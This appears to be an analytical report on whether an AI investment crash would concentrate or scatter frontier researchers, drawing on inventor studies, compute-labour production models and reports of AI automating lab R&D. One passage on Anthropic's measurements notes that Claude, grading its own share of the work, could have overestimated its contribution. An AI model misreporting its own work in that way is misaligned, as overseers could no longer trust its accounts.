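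There is less evidence about the other incumbents. DeepMind moved most of the AlphaFold2 authors to other work without necessarily reducing its research staff. But researchers may leave when a company cancels their project, even if it offers them another job, so a count of dismissals understates the pressure to leave.

### Jobs elsewhere

Researchers who could not get a job at another frontier developer, or did not want one, would have several options, but most would involve different work.

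Researchers who still hold university posts could return to them full time. Song, for example, is also a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. But few frontier researchers have such a post, and departments hire slowly, as Michael Kearns observed after AT&T's cuts. Few universities could pay for large training runs. They would suit people interested in theory, safety or smaller models, and perhaps those rich enough not to mind a lower salary.

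Financial firms pay better and can afford more computing power. One of them, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, founded the AI lab DeepSeek. Financial firms hired many displaced technology workers after the dot-com crash, and they could do so again if a crash were limited to AI valuations. But most would want the researchers to predict prices, and a credit crisis might put the firms themselves in financial trouble.

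Drug research has attracted a lot of money recently. Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026 and signed a research deal with the drug company Merck two days later, according to *Milestone Monday* (Eluri, 2026). But the same investors said they would no longer back anything with an AI label, and money was moving to companies that already had drugs in clinical trials. Isomorphic also began as an Alphabet company, so researchers who moved there from DeepMind would be changing fields more than leaving the incumbents.

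Foreign employers would gain most if the shock hit American companies and the United States abolished the grace period for workers who lose their visa sponsor. A researcher could leave for a lab in Paris or a government-funded project. But large American companies also have offices abroad, so a Google researcher could leave the country and still work for Google.

Some researchers might not look for a job. Those who have already sold tens of millions of dollars of shares can afford to wait a year, and a survey of employers would not show where they had gone.

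### The argument for concentration

A crash would leave fewer employers that could pay for frontier training, so those that remained could hire researchers cheaply. It might be the best chance an incumbent ever had to catch up with the independent labs. If Microsoft cut 2% from the $170 billion it plans to spend on capital projects in calendar 2026, it could pay 340 researchers $10 million each for a year.

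Large technology firms that can afford to hire researchers may choose not to. Lucent and AT&T cut research while they still had money, and shareholders who had just lost heavily on AI might press Alphabet or Meta to do the same. A large firm might also stop building data centres and so lose the computing power that attracted researchers. Google has already lost researchers to Anthropic, which shows that many who have a choice prefer to work elsewhere.

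Given these objections, incumbents would be unlikely to hire everyone available. The objections are weaker for the most sought-after researchers, who need only one or two willing employers. Those researchers would be left without an offer only if all the incumbents lost interest in frontier models at about the same time. That is conceivable after a collapse in AI valuations, but very unlikely if the only problem is a lack of venture capital for new labs.

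### The argument for dispersal

A crash would give thousands of people at once less reason to stay for their shares, just as their employers were cancelling projects. Babina's study of indebted companies suggests that some would leave to start their own businesses. Small firms in other industries might finally be able to afford to hire some of the rest.

Dozens of new labs also exist now, unlike in 2022, and those that raised money shortly before a crash could recruit while others were cutting staff. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion is about $28 million for each of its 43 employees. If a few labs in that position each hired 50 researchers from OpenAI or Google, they could noticeably change where elite researchers work.

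Few of these employers could support frontier training for long. New labs would have to make their money last until investors returned, which would discourage hiring and large experiments. Application startups and firms outside technology could employ many former frontier researchers, but would give most of them other work. Current employers can also give their best people more shares to persuade them to stay.

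Dispersal is therefore more plausible for people outside the small elite and for those who mainly want to do research that does not need the largest models. It would also be more likely if the shock hit AI companies while the rest of the economy was doing well, since other employers would then have money to hire the researchers.

### Signs of each outcome

The first sign of concentration would probably be sales of new labs. If Google or Meta bought several, or paid to license their technology and hired the founders, researchers would be gathering at established companies even without layoffs. If new labs closed and their staff joined different small companies, that would suggest researchers were scattering. The labs most worth monitoring would be new ones that had not raised money for 18 months, especially if their senior staff were leaving.

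Withdrawn job offers would also help show whether researchers were concentrating or scattering, and doctoral students finishing in the spring would notice them early. If new labs cancelled offers while Microsoft and Google kept theirs, applicants would have little choice but to join an incumbent. If the incumbents also cancelled offers or delayed start dates, researchers would have to look outside the frontier developers or stay where they were.

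The share of hires that go to the five largest employers is a useful measure of concentration, but it can rise even while those employers are losing researchers. Suppose they hire 500 of the 1,000 researchers who change jobs in a good year, and 300 of 400 in a bad one. Their share of hires rises from 50% to 75%, but if 350 researchers leave them in the bad year, they end it with 50 fewer than before. We therefore need to count both hires and departures, preferably for named research teams rather than whole companies, to tell which way people are moving.

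Sales of private shares might give a warning before any of this appears in career profiles. If a lab cancelled its next sale, or if the sale had more sellers than buyers, unlike Anthropic's in early 2026, staff would lose one of their main reasons to delay leaving. Large emergency share grants would suggest that the lab was worried about losing staff.

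## Do inventors produce more or less after joining a large firm?

If a crash moved frontier researchers to Google or Microsoft, the crash's effect on AI would depend partly on how much they produced there. Nobody has measured this for frontier researchers, but economists have measured it for inventors, the people named on patents. On average, inventors who joined large, old firms produced somewhat less than similar inventors who joined young ones. The reasons are disputed, and some may not apply to AI.

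### Higher pay and fewer patents

Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, used payroll records and patents granted between 2000 and 2016 to follow the careers of about 760,000 American inventors. They defined incumbents as firms more than 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees, much as in Akcigit's later study of AI researchers, and young firms as those no more than five years old. The share of inventors employed by incumbents rose from 49% in 2000 to 57% in 2016, while the rate at which inventors founded businesses fell by about 44%.

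Large firms and young firms attract different people, so comparing their inventors directly would be misleading. The researchers therefore matched each inventor who joined a young firm with one who joined an incumbent in the same quarter and sector, was close in age, and had a similar record over the previous four years. The table shows how the inventors who joined incumbents did after the move, relative to their matches.

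| Measure | Incumbents' recruits, relative to young firms' recruits |
|---|---|
| Earnings | 12.6% higher |
| Patent applications (that later succeeded) | 6% lower |
| Citations from later patents | 11.9% lower |
| Citations per application | 11.3% lower |
| Independent claims, a measure of a patent's breadth | 5.4% lower |
| Share of citations going to the employer's own patents | 37.7% higher |

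The gap in applications grew from about 4% in the year of the move to more than 8% four years later. The last row suggests that the incumbents' recruits did more incremental work, building on what their employer already had. Large firms own more patents, so they would cite themselves more often by chance, but a simulation showed that chance accounted for less than a tenth of the difference.

Inventors who joined young firms filed about 21% fewer patent applications a year than before the move, and those who joined incumbents filed about 27% fewer, so most of the fall was unrelated to the type of firm. The sample included only inventors with at least one patent in the four years before the move, so many had probably just had an unusually productive period and would have patented less wherever they went.

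Akcigit and Goldschlag acknowledge that their estimates are not causal. Inventors may choose a startup because they have an ambitious idea, or a large firm because they want regular hours, and four years of patent records would not show these differences. The moves took place from 2005 to 2012, which includes the financial crisis, but the recession is unlikely to explain the result because the gaps in pay and citations were larger when the researchers used only moves from 2005 and 2006.

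The comparison also leaves out some of the moves that matter most in AI. OpenAI, founded in 2015, now falls between the age ranges for young firms and incumbents. The typical young firm is also very different from a new AI lab. Companies that inventors founded started with about eight employees on average, and few could have had a billion dollars to spend.

### Paying for an idea and leaving it unused

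Akcigit and Goldschlag explain the results with a model in which an incumbent hires an inventor to stop a rival from using the inventor's idea. Suppose a company earns $100 million from a product. An inventor at a startup knows how to make a better version that would earn $120 million but cost $50 million to develop. The startup has no income from the old product to lose, so it would gain $70 million by developing the new version and taking over the market. The incumbent would spend $50 million to earn only $20 million more, so it has no reason to develop the idea itself.

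But if the startup goes ahead, the incumbent loses its $100 million. The incumbent can therefore afford to pay the inventor up to $100 million, while the startup can pay at most $70 million. The inventor joins the incumbent for a sum between the two, and nobody develops the idea. These figures are made up, but they meet the model's main condition, that development costs more than the idea would add to the incumbent's profits and less than it would earn a newcomer. The incumbent would develop the idea if doing so cost only $10 million, and nobody would if it cost $130 million.

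The model predicts higher pay and lower output at incumbents, and the data show both. But nobody observed an incumbent shelving an idea, and large firms usually pay more anyway. A firm that wanted to keep an idea from its rivals would have good reason to patent it, even if it never planned to use it, so shelving might leave the number of patents unchanged or even increase it.

### Bureaucracy and bargaining power

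A more familiar explanation is that people in large organisations spend more time in meetings and waiting for approval. Akcigit and Goldschlag tried to test whether new recruits at incumbents had more trouble fitting into existing projects, by checking how often they patented in a field that was new to them. Recruits at incumbents did so slightly less often than recruits at young firms. This is weak evidence against bureaucracy, since an inventor can work in a familiar field and still have to wait for approval to run an experiment. The researchers had better evidence against another possibility, that large firms turn inventors into managers. They found that 31% of inventors at young firms were managers, compared with 23% at incumbents.

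Inventors may also try less hard when they have fewer places to go. *Talent-Consolidating Mergers* (He and Xue, 2026) studied about 3,300 mergers between American firms that employed inventors. Some left inventors in a particular field with far fewer possible employers, because the two firms had competed for the same specialists. These inventors produced 15 to 20% fewer patents a year than colleagues whose field the merger had hardly affected. The two groups' patenting had followed similar trends before the mergers.

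Inventors normally earned about 3% more after a successful patent. After a merger that removed much of the competition for their skills, they earned almost nothing extra for one, so they had less reason to make the effort. They also became less likely to leave. Mergers between firms that sold competing products did not reduce patenting any more than other mergers did, even though buyers in those deals would have the most reason to shelve the other firm's ideas. This counts somewhat against shelving as a general explanation for reduced patenting.

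The inventors in He and Xue's study ended up with lower pay, so the results do not explain why incumbents' recruits earn more. The results apply better to people who already work at a large company when its competitors disappear. If a crash closed several AI labs, researchers at the surviving labs could be in that position. The most sought-after researchers would probably still have two or three employers bidding for them, which may be enough to keep their rewards high. A specialist in work that only two labs do would lose much more if one of them closed.

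### Hiring that raises rivals' costs

An incumbent can also slow its rivals even when it puts everyone it hires to work. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) models industries that each have one dominant firm and many potential startups. The dominant firm hires researchers first, and its hiring sets the wage that every firm in the industry has to pay. Each potential startup then decides whether a researcher is worth that wage.

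Suppose a startup needs one researcher and would make $100 million if it succeeded. If researchers cost $2 million, the startup is worth founding if it has at least a 2% chance of success. If the incumbent hires so many researchers that the wage rises to $3 million, startups with a chance between 2% and 3% are no longer worth founding. The incumbent pays more for its own staff but is less likely to lose its market.

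This works best when the supply of researchers is nearly fixed. The basic model assumes a fixed number in the economy, so higher pay in one industry can only draw them from others. If many were willing to switch, the incumbent would have to hire most of the newcomers to keep the wage up, but when hardly any can switch because their knowledge is too specialised, a little extra hiring raises the wage a lot.

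Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used American patent applications from 1970 to 2019 to find out how fixed the supply of inventors is. They estimated each patent's value from the rise in the company's share price when the patent was granted. When patents in a field became 1% more valuable, inventors' work in that field rose by only 0.14%. The response was 0.17% up to 1995 and 0.07% afterwards. It was larger over ten years, because students could train for the better-paid field, but still small. The supply of frontier AI researchers probably also responds little in the short run, since people can only gain experience of huge training runs at the few companies that do them.

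The evidence that incumbents use hiring to hold back rivals is less direct. In industries where listed companies increased their research spending, fewer new firms appeared over the next five years, other companies' productivity grew more slowly, and the companies that spent more survived longer. All three patterns were stronger where researchers were less able to switch fields. But the study has no data on why companies hired people, and a company that was already pulling ahead might both spend more on research and discourage newcomers. The patterns also disappeared or reversed with the ten-year measure of supply instead of the one-year measure.

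By the paper's estimate, doubling research spending predicts a fall of about half a percentage point in the share of firms that are new. The paper's text gives a fall of 0.76 points for a 1% increase in spending, but this overstates the effect because the calculation uses the logarithm of spending.

Defensive hiring doesn't necessarily slow technical progress, even in the model. The incumbent's extra researchers also invent, so progress slows only if they are less productive there than they would have been at the startups that gave up. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fitted a fuller version of the model to American data, they assumed that incumbents were no better at research than the least capable startup, so growth was likely to fall as incumbents hired more researchers. In that version, the fall in researchers' willingness to switch fields since the mid-1990s raised incumbents'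 share of researchers from 48% to about 55%, but reduced yearly technological growth only from 1.30% to 1.27%.

In frontier AI, a company that hired defensively would share the benefit with its competitors. If Meta paid $100 million for a researcher mainly to keep that person from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would benefit too. A financial shock would further weaken the motive for defensive hiring. Startups that can't raise money won't be hiring, so an incumbent would gain little by bidding up researchers' pay and would more likely try to pay less.

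### What newcomers do for their colleagues

Researchers who move can also change how much their new colleagues produce. LinkedIn job histories matched to American patents show that when inventors who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs joined other firms, the inventors already working there went on to patent more, and their patents received more citations. The gains appeared quickly, lasted several years and went mainly to inventors who had been less productive before. The most productive inventors gained little or produced slightly less.

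The newcomers may have brought technical knowledge and outside contacts that the best inventors were more likely to have already. The best inventors may also have spent time helping the newcomers settle in. But part of this pattern could be a coincidence of timing, because people who have just had a few bad years tend to improve and people who have just had very good ones tend to decline, whoever joins their team. Unless the comparison group had the same ups and downs, this would make newcomers seem to help the weaker inventors and hold back the stronger ones.

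*Inventors' Coworker Networks and Innovation* supports the idea that knowledge moves with people. It examines firms whose inventors had once worked with someone who later lost a job elsewhere. These firms became more likely to hire the former coworker, and those that did became more innovative. The hiring followed a job loss at another company, so it is less likely that the firms were simply expanding to pursue a promising project they already had.

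Because of these spillovers, a firm can gain from a recruit whose own output falls. If someone produces 6% less after joining an incumbent, but ten equally productive colleagues each produce 1% more, their combined gain exceeds the loss. An AI lab might gain even more from a newcomer who knows which expensive experiments have already failed elsewhere. But frontier teams consist largely of very productive people, who gained least from displaced inventors.

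A firm's total output can also rise while output per person falls. After the Depression pushed young inventors towards large companies, those companies patented more for decades in the counties that the banking crisis had hit hardest. This is compatible with Akcigit and Goldschlag's findings, because a company with 20% more inventors who each produce 6% less still produces about 13% more. To judge the effect on the whole field, we would also need to know what the inventors would have produced elsewhere. In the 1930s, many of them could not have found the money to work independently.

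### Patents as a measure of AI research

All these studies of inventors rely on patents, which are a poor measure of AI research. Akcigit and colleagues' study of AI scientists who left universities for industry shows how much the choice of measure matters. Those who left wrote 65% fewer papers a year than scientists who moved between universities, but obtained 530% more patents. The patent figure is so high because academics rarely patent anything, and the scientists' chance of patenting rose by only six percentage points. Around 2019, 68% of AI researchers in the United States worked in industry, which produced 95% of AI patents but only 32% of AI papers.

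Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, also found that researchers publish less after joining a top firm. They estimate that such moves reduce the number of published papers by about 1,000 a year in AI and 2,000 in other areas of computer science. Those researchers presumably kept working, and if so, much of what they discovered must have stayed inside their companies.

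Secrecy also makes it hard to judge the quality of what companies do publish. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that researchers' work tends to become less novel and less influential after they move to industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) finds that papers funded by big technology companies have more citation impact than others. Both findings can be true because the first compares researchers' work before and after a move, while the second compares papers by funding. But if a company publishes only what its rivals can't use, its researchers' papers could become less interesting even as their actual work improves.

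The recent history of AI suggests that companies' share of conference papers can be a misleading measure of their progress. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), the share of experimental papers with an industry author at five major AI conferences has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. In the years after that peak, companies released ChatGPT and much better models.

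The most valuable results may never become public. A researcher who finds a way to train a model with a tenth less computing power can use it in the next model without publishing or patenting it. Competitors will notice that the model is better, but not why, and the people responsible are unlikely to be named, even in a detailed announcement. Patents are also a slow measure of output. Akcigit and Goldschlag counted citations over the five years after a patent was granted, by which time most AI methods are out of date.

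Patent counts could bias the comparison between large and young firms in either direction. Startups may file patents to impress investors while large AI companies keep their methods secret, in which case the 6% gap would exaggerate the difference in real output. But large companies also file patents to protect themselves in lawsuits, which would make the gap understate the difference. The study supports the claim that an employer's age and size can affect what researchers do more strongly than it supports any estimate of how much a move to Google would change an AI researcher's output.

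### Leaving ideas unused during a race

An incumbent has much less reason to shelve an idea when several rivals could develop it. In the earlier example, suppose two startups each employ someone who knows how to improve the product. Hiring only one of these inventors would not help, because the other startup would still take the market. The incumbent would have to outbid both startups, at $70 million or more each, to protect $100 million. It would do better to develop the idea itself. If a rival is certain to launch the improved product unless the incumbent does so first, the incumbent gets $70 million by launching it and nothing otherwise.

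Frontier AI is closer to this case than to a market with one dominant firm and one inventor. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta employ people with similar knowledge, and researchers move between them often enough to spread ideas. Amazon and Google also own parts of Anthropic, so they would lose money if they held it back.

Google was slow to release the chatbot that Noam Shazeer had helped build, which is the closest recent example in AI of a firm shelving an idea. But Google had not hired Shazeer to keep the idea from a competitor, and it may have worried more about its reputation than about its search business. The idea was still used, because Shazeer left to pursue it at Character.ai.

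Some people argue that AI companies keep researchers idle on purpose. In a working paper, Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian say they think large companies hire scarce AI researchers partly so that challengers can't, and they want limits on garden leave. Truth on the Market's *Gotta Catch ’Em All?* criticises the paper, saying its data show only that one group of software firms kept more of its skilled employees after the US Supreme Court weakened patent protection. That has an innocent explanation, since a firm that can no longer rely on patents has to rely on secrecy, and so will try harder to keep the people who know its secrets.

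Garden leave keeps researchers idle only after they have resigned. Until then, a company like Google has good reason to use their ideas as long as a competitor might release a better model first. A crash that closed most of its competitors would weaken that reason and leave researchers with fewer places to take an idea that Google did not want.

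## Would AI progress speed up or slow down if researchers were concentrated or scattered?

When a researcher leaves a small lab for Google, the effect on the field depends on both employers, because Google has one more person sharing its computers and the small lab has one fewer. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for calculating output from the amount of each input. In AI research, the main inputs are researchers and research compute.

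### Two firms and a hundred researchers

Suppose a firm's research output is the square root of the product of its compute and its number of researchers. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling only the researchers raises it by about 41%, because they share the same computers. Suppose also that firm A has 90 units of compute and firm B has 10.

| Invented case | Researchers at A | Researchers at B | Total output |
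|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 50 | 89.4 |
| 40 researchers move from B to A | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| The same move, but each mover becomes 10% less effective | 90 | 10 | 98.0 |
| Everyone moves to A, and B's compute lies idle | 100 | 0 | 94.9 |
| 40 researchers move from A to B | 10 | 90 | 60 |

Moving 40 people from B to A raises total output by 12%. Before the move, each person at B had 0.2 units of compute and each person at A had 1.8. Afterwards, everyone has one unit. The ten people still at B are more useful there, because its computers would produce nothing if they left. In practice that loss might not last long, since a creditor or cloud supplier would soon rent the idle computers to somebody else.

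Inventors who joined incumbents filed about 6% fewer patents than those who joined young firms. Even if the movers here became 10% less effective, that would cancel only about a fifth of the gain from concentration. They would have to become half as effective to cancel all of it. The harm from scattering is larger than the gain from concentration, because the 40 people who leave A cannot take its computers with them.

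In this example, the effect on progress depends on compute per researcher, not the size of the firm. Researchers who left a frontier lab for a university would usually have far less compute. But a well-funded new lab with few customers may have more research compute per person than Google, in which case a move from that lab to Google could reduce the field's output.

### Can researchers make up for a lack of compute?

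In the square-root formula, researchers can partly replace compute, for example by planning experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a firm changes its ratio of compute to researchers when their relative price changes by 1%. It is zero if neither can replace the other, and one in the square-root formula. The higher the elasticity, the less it matters where people work.

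| Elasticity of substitution | Total output before the move | After 40 researchers move to A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (each researcher needs one unit of compute) | 60 | 100 | 67% |
| 1 (the square-root formula) | 89.4 | 100 | 12% |
| 2.58 | 95.9 | 100 | 4% |

The elasticity of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs used far more of it per researcher. If the labs were replacing expensive researchers with cheaper compute, the two are good substitutes.

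But a lab may need to test its ideas on models almost as large as its best one, and those models have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate that replaced a lab's raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could afford. The cost of one such experiment had risen faster than researchers' pay, yet labs were spending a growing share of their money on experiments, as firms do when they have no good substitute for something that is becoming more expensive. The second estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

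The two estimates imply very different things about a crash, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. A different calculation lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of one, although they describe all their checks as giving similar results.

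Whitfill and Wu later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that labs could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

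Some separate evidence suggests that large amounts of compute are hard to replace. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better training methods save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Frontier developers have become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers have gained far less. If this is right, the same idea is worth more in a lab that can afford a huge training run. That favours concentration, though the study did not measure how many researchers it takes to find such ideas.

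The example depends less on the relative importance of the two inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, since pay makes up about 70% of research spending in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was only about a third of the cost of developing AI models. With a weight of either 0.7 or one third, moving 40 people to A raises output by about 10% instead of 12%.

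### Duplicated work and secrets

The example adds the two firms' output, which assumes they never discover the same thing. If half of what B finds is already known at A, the useful total is 78.3 before the 40 researchers move and 95 afterwards, a gain of 21%.

Nobody has measured how much work frontier labs duplicate, but they clearly keep useful knowledge from each other. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, study its research. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right about the value of that information, its rivals are using time and compute to find it themselves.

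Putting everyone in one company would not remove all duplication. Two teams at Google can run the same experiment without knowing it, and a hundred people often produce less than twice as much as fifty because they have similar ideas. Whitfill and Wu include a parallelisation penalty in their model to account for this, but they did not estimate its size. Some repetition is useful, because a second lab may find that a promising result was a mistake.

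Researchers who change jobs matter more when labs keep their methods secret, because job moves are then one of the few ways those methods spread. If a lab with 20% of the field's compute finds a way to make its computers do 10% more work, the field gains 2%. If people carry the method to every other lab, the field gains 10%.

If most researchers stayed in their jobs during a crash because few employers were hiring, ideas would spread more slowly. But if a large lab closed and its staff went to four competitors, all four would learn its best methods within months. Such a move could speed up the field even if it reduced a researcher's own output.

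### Ideas that a large company neglects

More employers usually means more people deciding which ideas to try. Suppose each lab backs one long shot with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with five labs and 19% with two. But a large lab could back several long shots itself, so the number of employers matters only if companies drop ideas that others would have pursued.

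Noam Shazeer left Google to pursue a chatbot idea at Character.ai, which opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, six months before Google opened Bard. His departure almost certainly brought the idea to users sooner. The gain for the field was smaller, since OpenAI released ChatGPT without him in November 2022.

Meta's protein researchers are another example. They could continue their work at EvolutionaryScale only because investors paid for the compute. If Meta had dismissed them after a general crash, the project might have ended.

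Google may also have neglected AI agents that write software, which later became one of the field's most important products. A DeepMind employee who had worked on training models told Axios that the company had not prioritised these agents while it was defending its search business from ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). This is one person's account, but it fits the argument for variety, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no search business to defend and so were free to work on coding agents.

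Google may have neglected biology research when it tried to catch up in coding. According to Turing Post, it moved AlphaFold's John Jumper to a coding team a few months before he left for Anthropic. There is no public evidence yet that his departure has sped up any biology research.

Small labs add less variety to AI research than you might expect from their number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A lab that could only test small models would abandon such a method. Scattering researchers would therefore help most with ideas that are cheap to test or that a rich investor will fund at scale.

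### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now do a lot of the work that these formulas assign to people. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

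凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its work. Anthropic used July's work records, internal messages and other documents to compile about 15,000 tasks, which it sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude graded how much of it was automated. Claude could easily have overestimated its own contribution, but a constant bias is unlikely to explain such a large rise since February.

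Other labs' results are less clear. Google DeepMind said in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true if AI's help has only made up for research getting harder. Kavukcuoglu's claim also came from an interview, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

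*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a much larger effect at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models.

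METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up in the next year. This would be important evidence that research can accelerate without a matching increase in compute. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

If AI does more of the research, it matters less where the average researcher works. Suppose AI systems do the work of one extra researcher for each unit of compute a firm has, without reducing the compute available for its experiments. Firm A then has the equivalent of 140 researchers and firm B has 60, and their total output is 136.7. Moving 40 people from B to A raises output by 3%, compared with 12% without the AI systems. Moving 40 from A to B reduces it by about 7.5%, compared with 33%.

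Estimates of how much labour contributes to progress agree in direction but differ in size. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI progress would double if researchers could work about five times as fast. Anthropic's own estimate implied that they would need to work about 40 times as fast. In a formula like the one above, Redwood's guess means raising labour to the power of 0.43, close to the square root. Anthropic's estimate means a power of 0.19, and the 40 movers would then raise total output by only about 6%, even without any AI workers.

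However, a few people may become more important. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that must all be done, so speeding up some of them helps less and less while people still have to do the rest. If AI can write the code and run the experiments, progress depends on the people who can choose the right experiments.

METR's November results suggest that this kind of judgment is still scarce. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated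 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful.

That advantage may not last. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment about what to do next 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by the following April, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because designing a whole evaluation is harder than choosing the next step of an existing project.

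AI assistance gives researchers another reason to be at a frontier lab. The labs use models internally before releasing them, and they can afford to run many more copies than a university or small startup. Someone who left Anthropic during a crash could lose a strong AI assistant as well as the compute for experiments.

### One year and five years after a shock

A shock could also reduce the total amount of compute, which would slow research even if nobody changed jobs. We can compare this with the effect of moving people by converting both into time. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier labs' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If total research effort doubles or triples every year, a one-off gain of 12% equals five to eight weeks of normal growth.

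The table starts from the two-firm example and shows how far ahead or behind AI progress would be. For moves of people, it uses a standard model in which each discovery makes the next one harder, so the benefit of a better arrangement grows over the first few years and then levels off. For changes in compute, it assumes that progress keeps pace with compute growth.

| Invented change | After one year | After five years |
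|---|---|---|
| 40 of the 100 researchers move to the firm with more compute | About four weeks ahead | Five to eight weeks ahead |
| 40 of the 100 move to the firm with less compute | About three months behind | Four to seven months behind |
| The field buys 20% fewer chips for one year, then growth returns to normal | Up to six weeks behind | About six weeks behind |
| Growth in compute halves and stays there | Up to six months behind | About two and a half years behind |

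A fairly small cut in chip purchases could therefore cancel the gain from a very large concentration of researchers. Alphabet and Amazon would have to cut capital spending by about a fifth just to stop spending more cash than their operations bring in, so the third case is quite realistic. A halt in venture capital for new labs would reduce total compute much less, because incumbents buy most of the chips, and concentration could then speed up progress slightly. A fall in AI valuations that hit both incumbents and independent labs would probably slow progress, wherever the researchers went.

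The last row is a severe case and depends on a disputed assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which better algorithms come from experimental compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Its forecast is mainly illustrative. In it, AI that can do a month-long task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 if compute grows more slowly. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable, and it rules out AI researchers speeding up progress on their own.

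The dates in that forecast are already out of date. Going from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours requires fewer than three more doublings. That would take around nine months at the pace METR measured in November, and about nineteen at half that pace. A shock in early 2027 might not even halve the pace, because chips that companies had already bought would keep working and new ones would keep arriving for a while.

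Using AI systems as researchers would not remove the dependence on compute, since they run on it too. A lab that lost a third of its computers would have to run fewer experiments, run fewer AI researchers, or serve fewer customers and lose income. The delays could be much smaller, though, if AI kept finding ways to do the same research with less compute.

The five-year estimates would be of little use if AI progress began to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would happen if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents appeared, and they think the effect is growing. If it reached 15%, an early lead or delay could grow over time instead of levelling off.

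If that doesn't happen, scattering might look better after five years than it does in the table. A researcher who returned to a university in 2027 might train two or three doctoral students by 2032, and a new lab might have shown by then that a neglected idea works. Neither would speed up progress much in the first year, when losing compute would already be slowing the researchers' own work.
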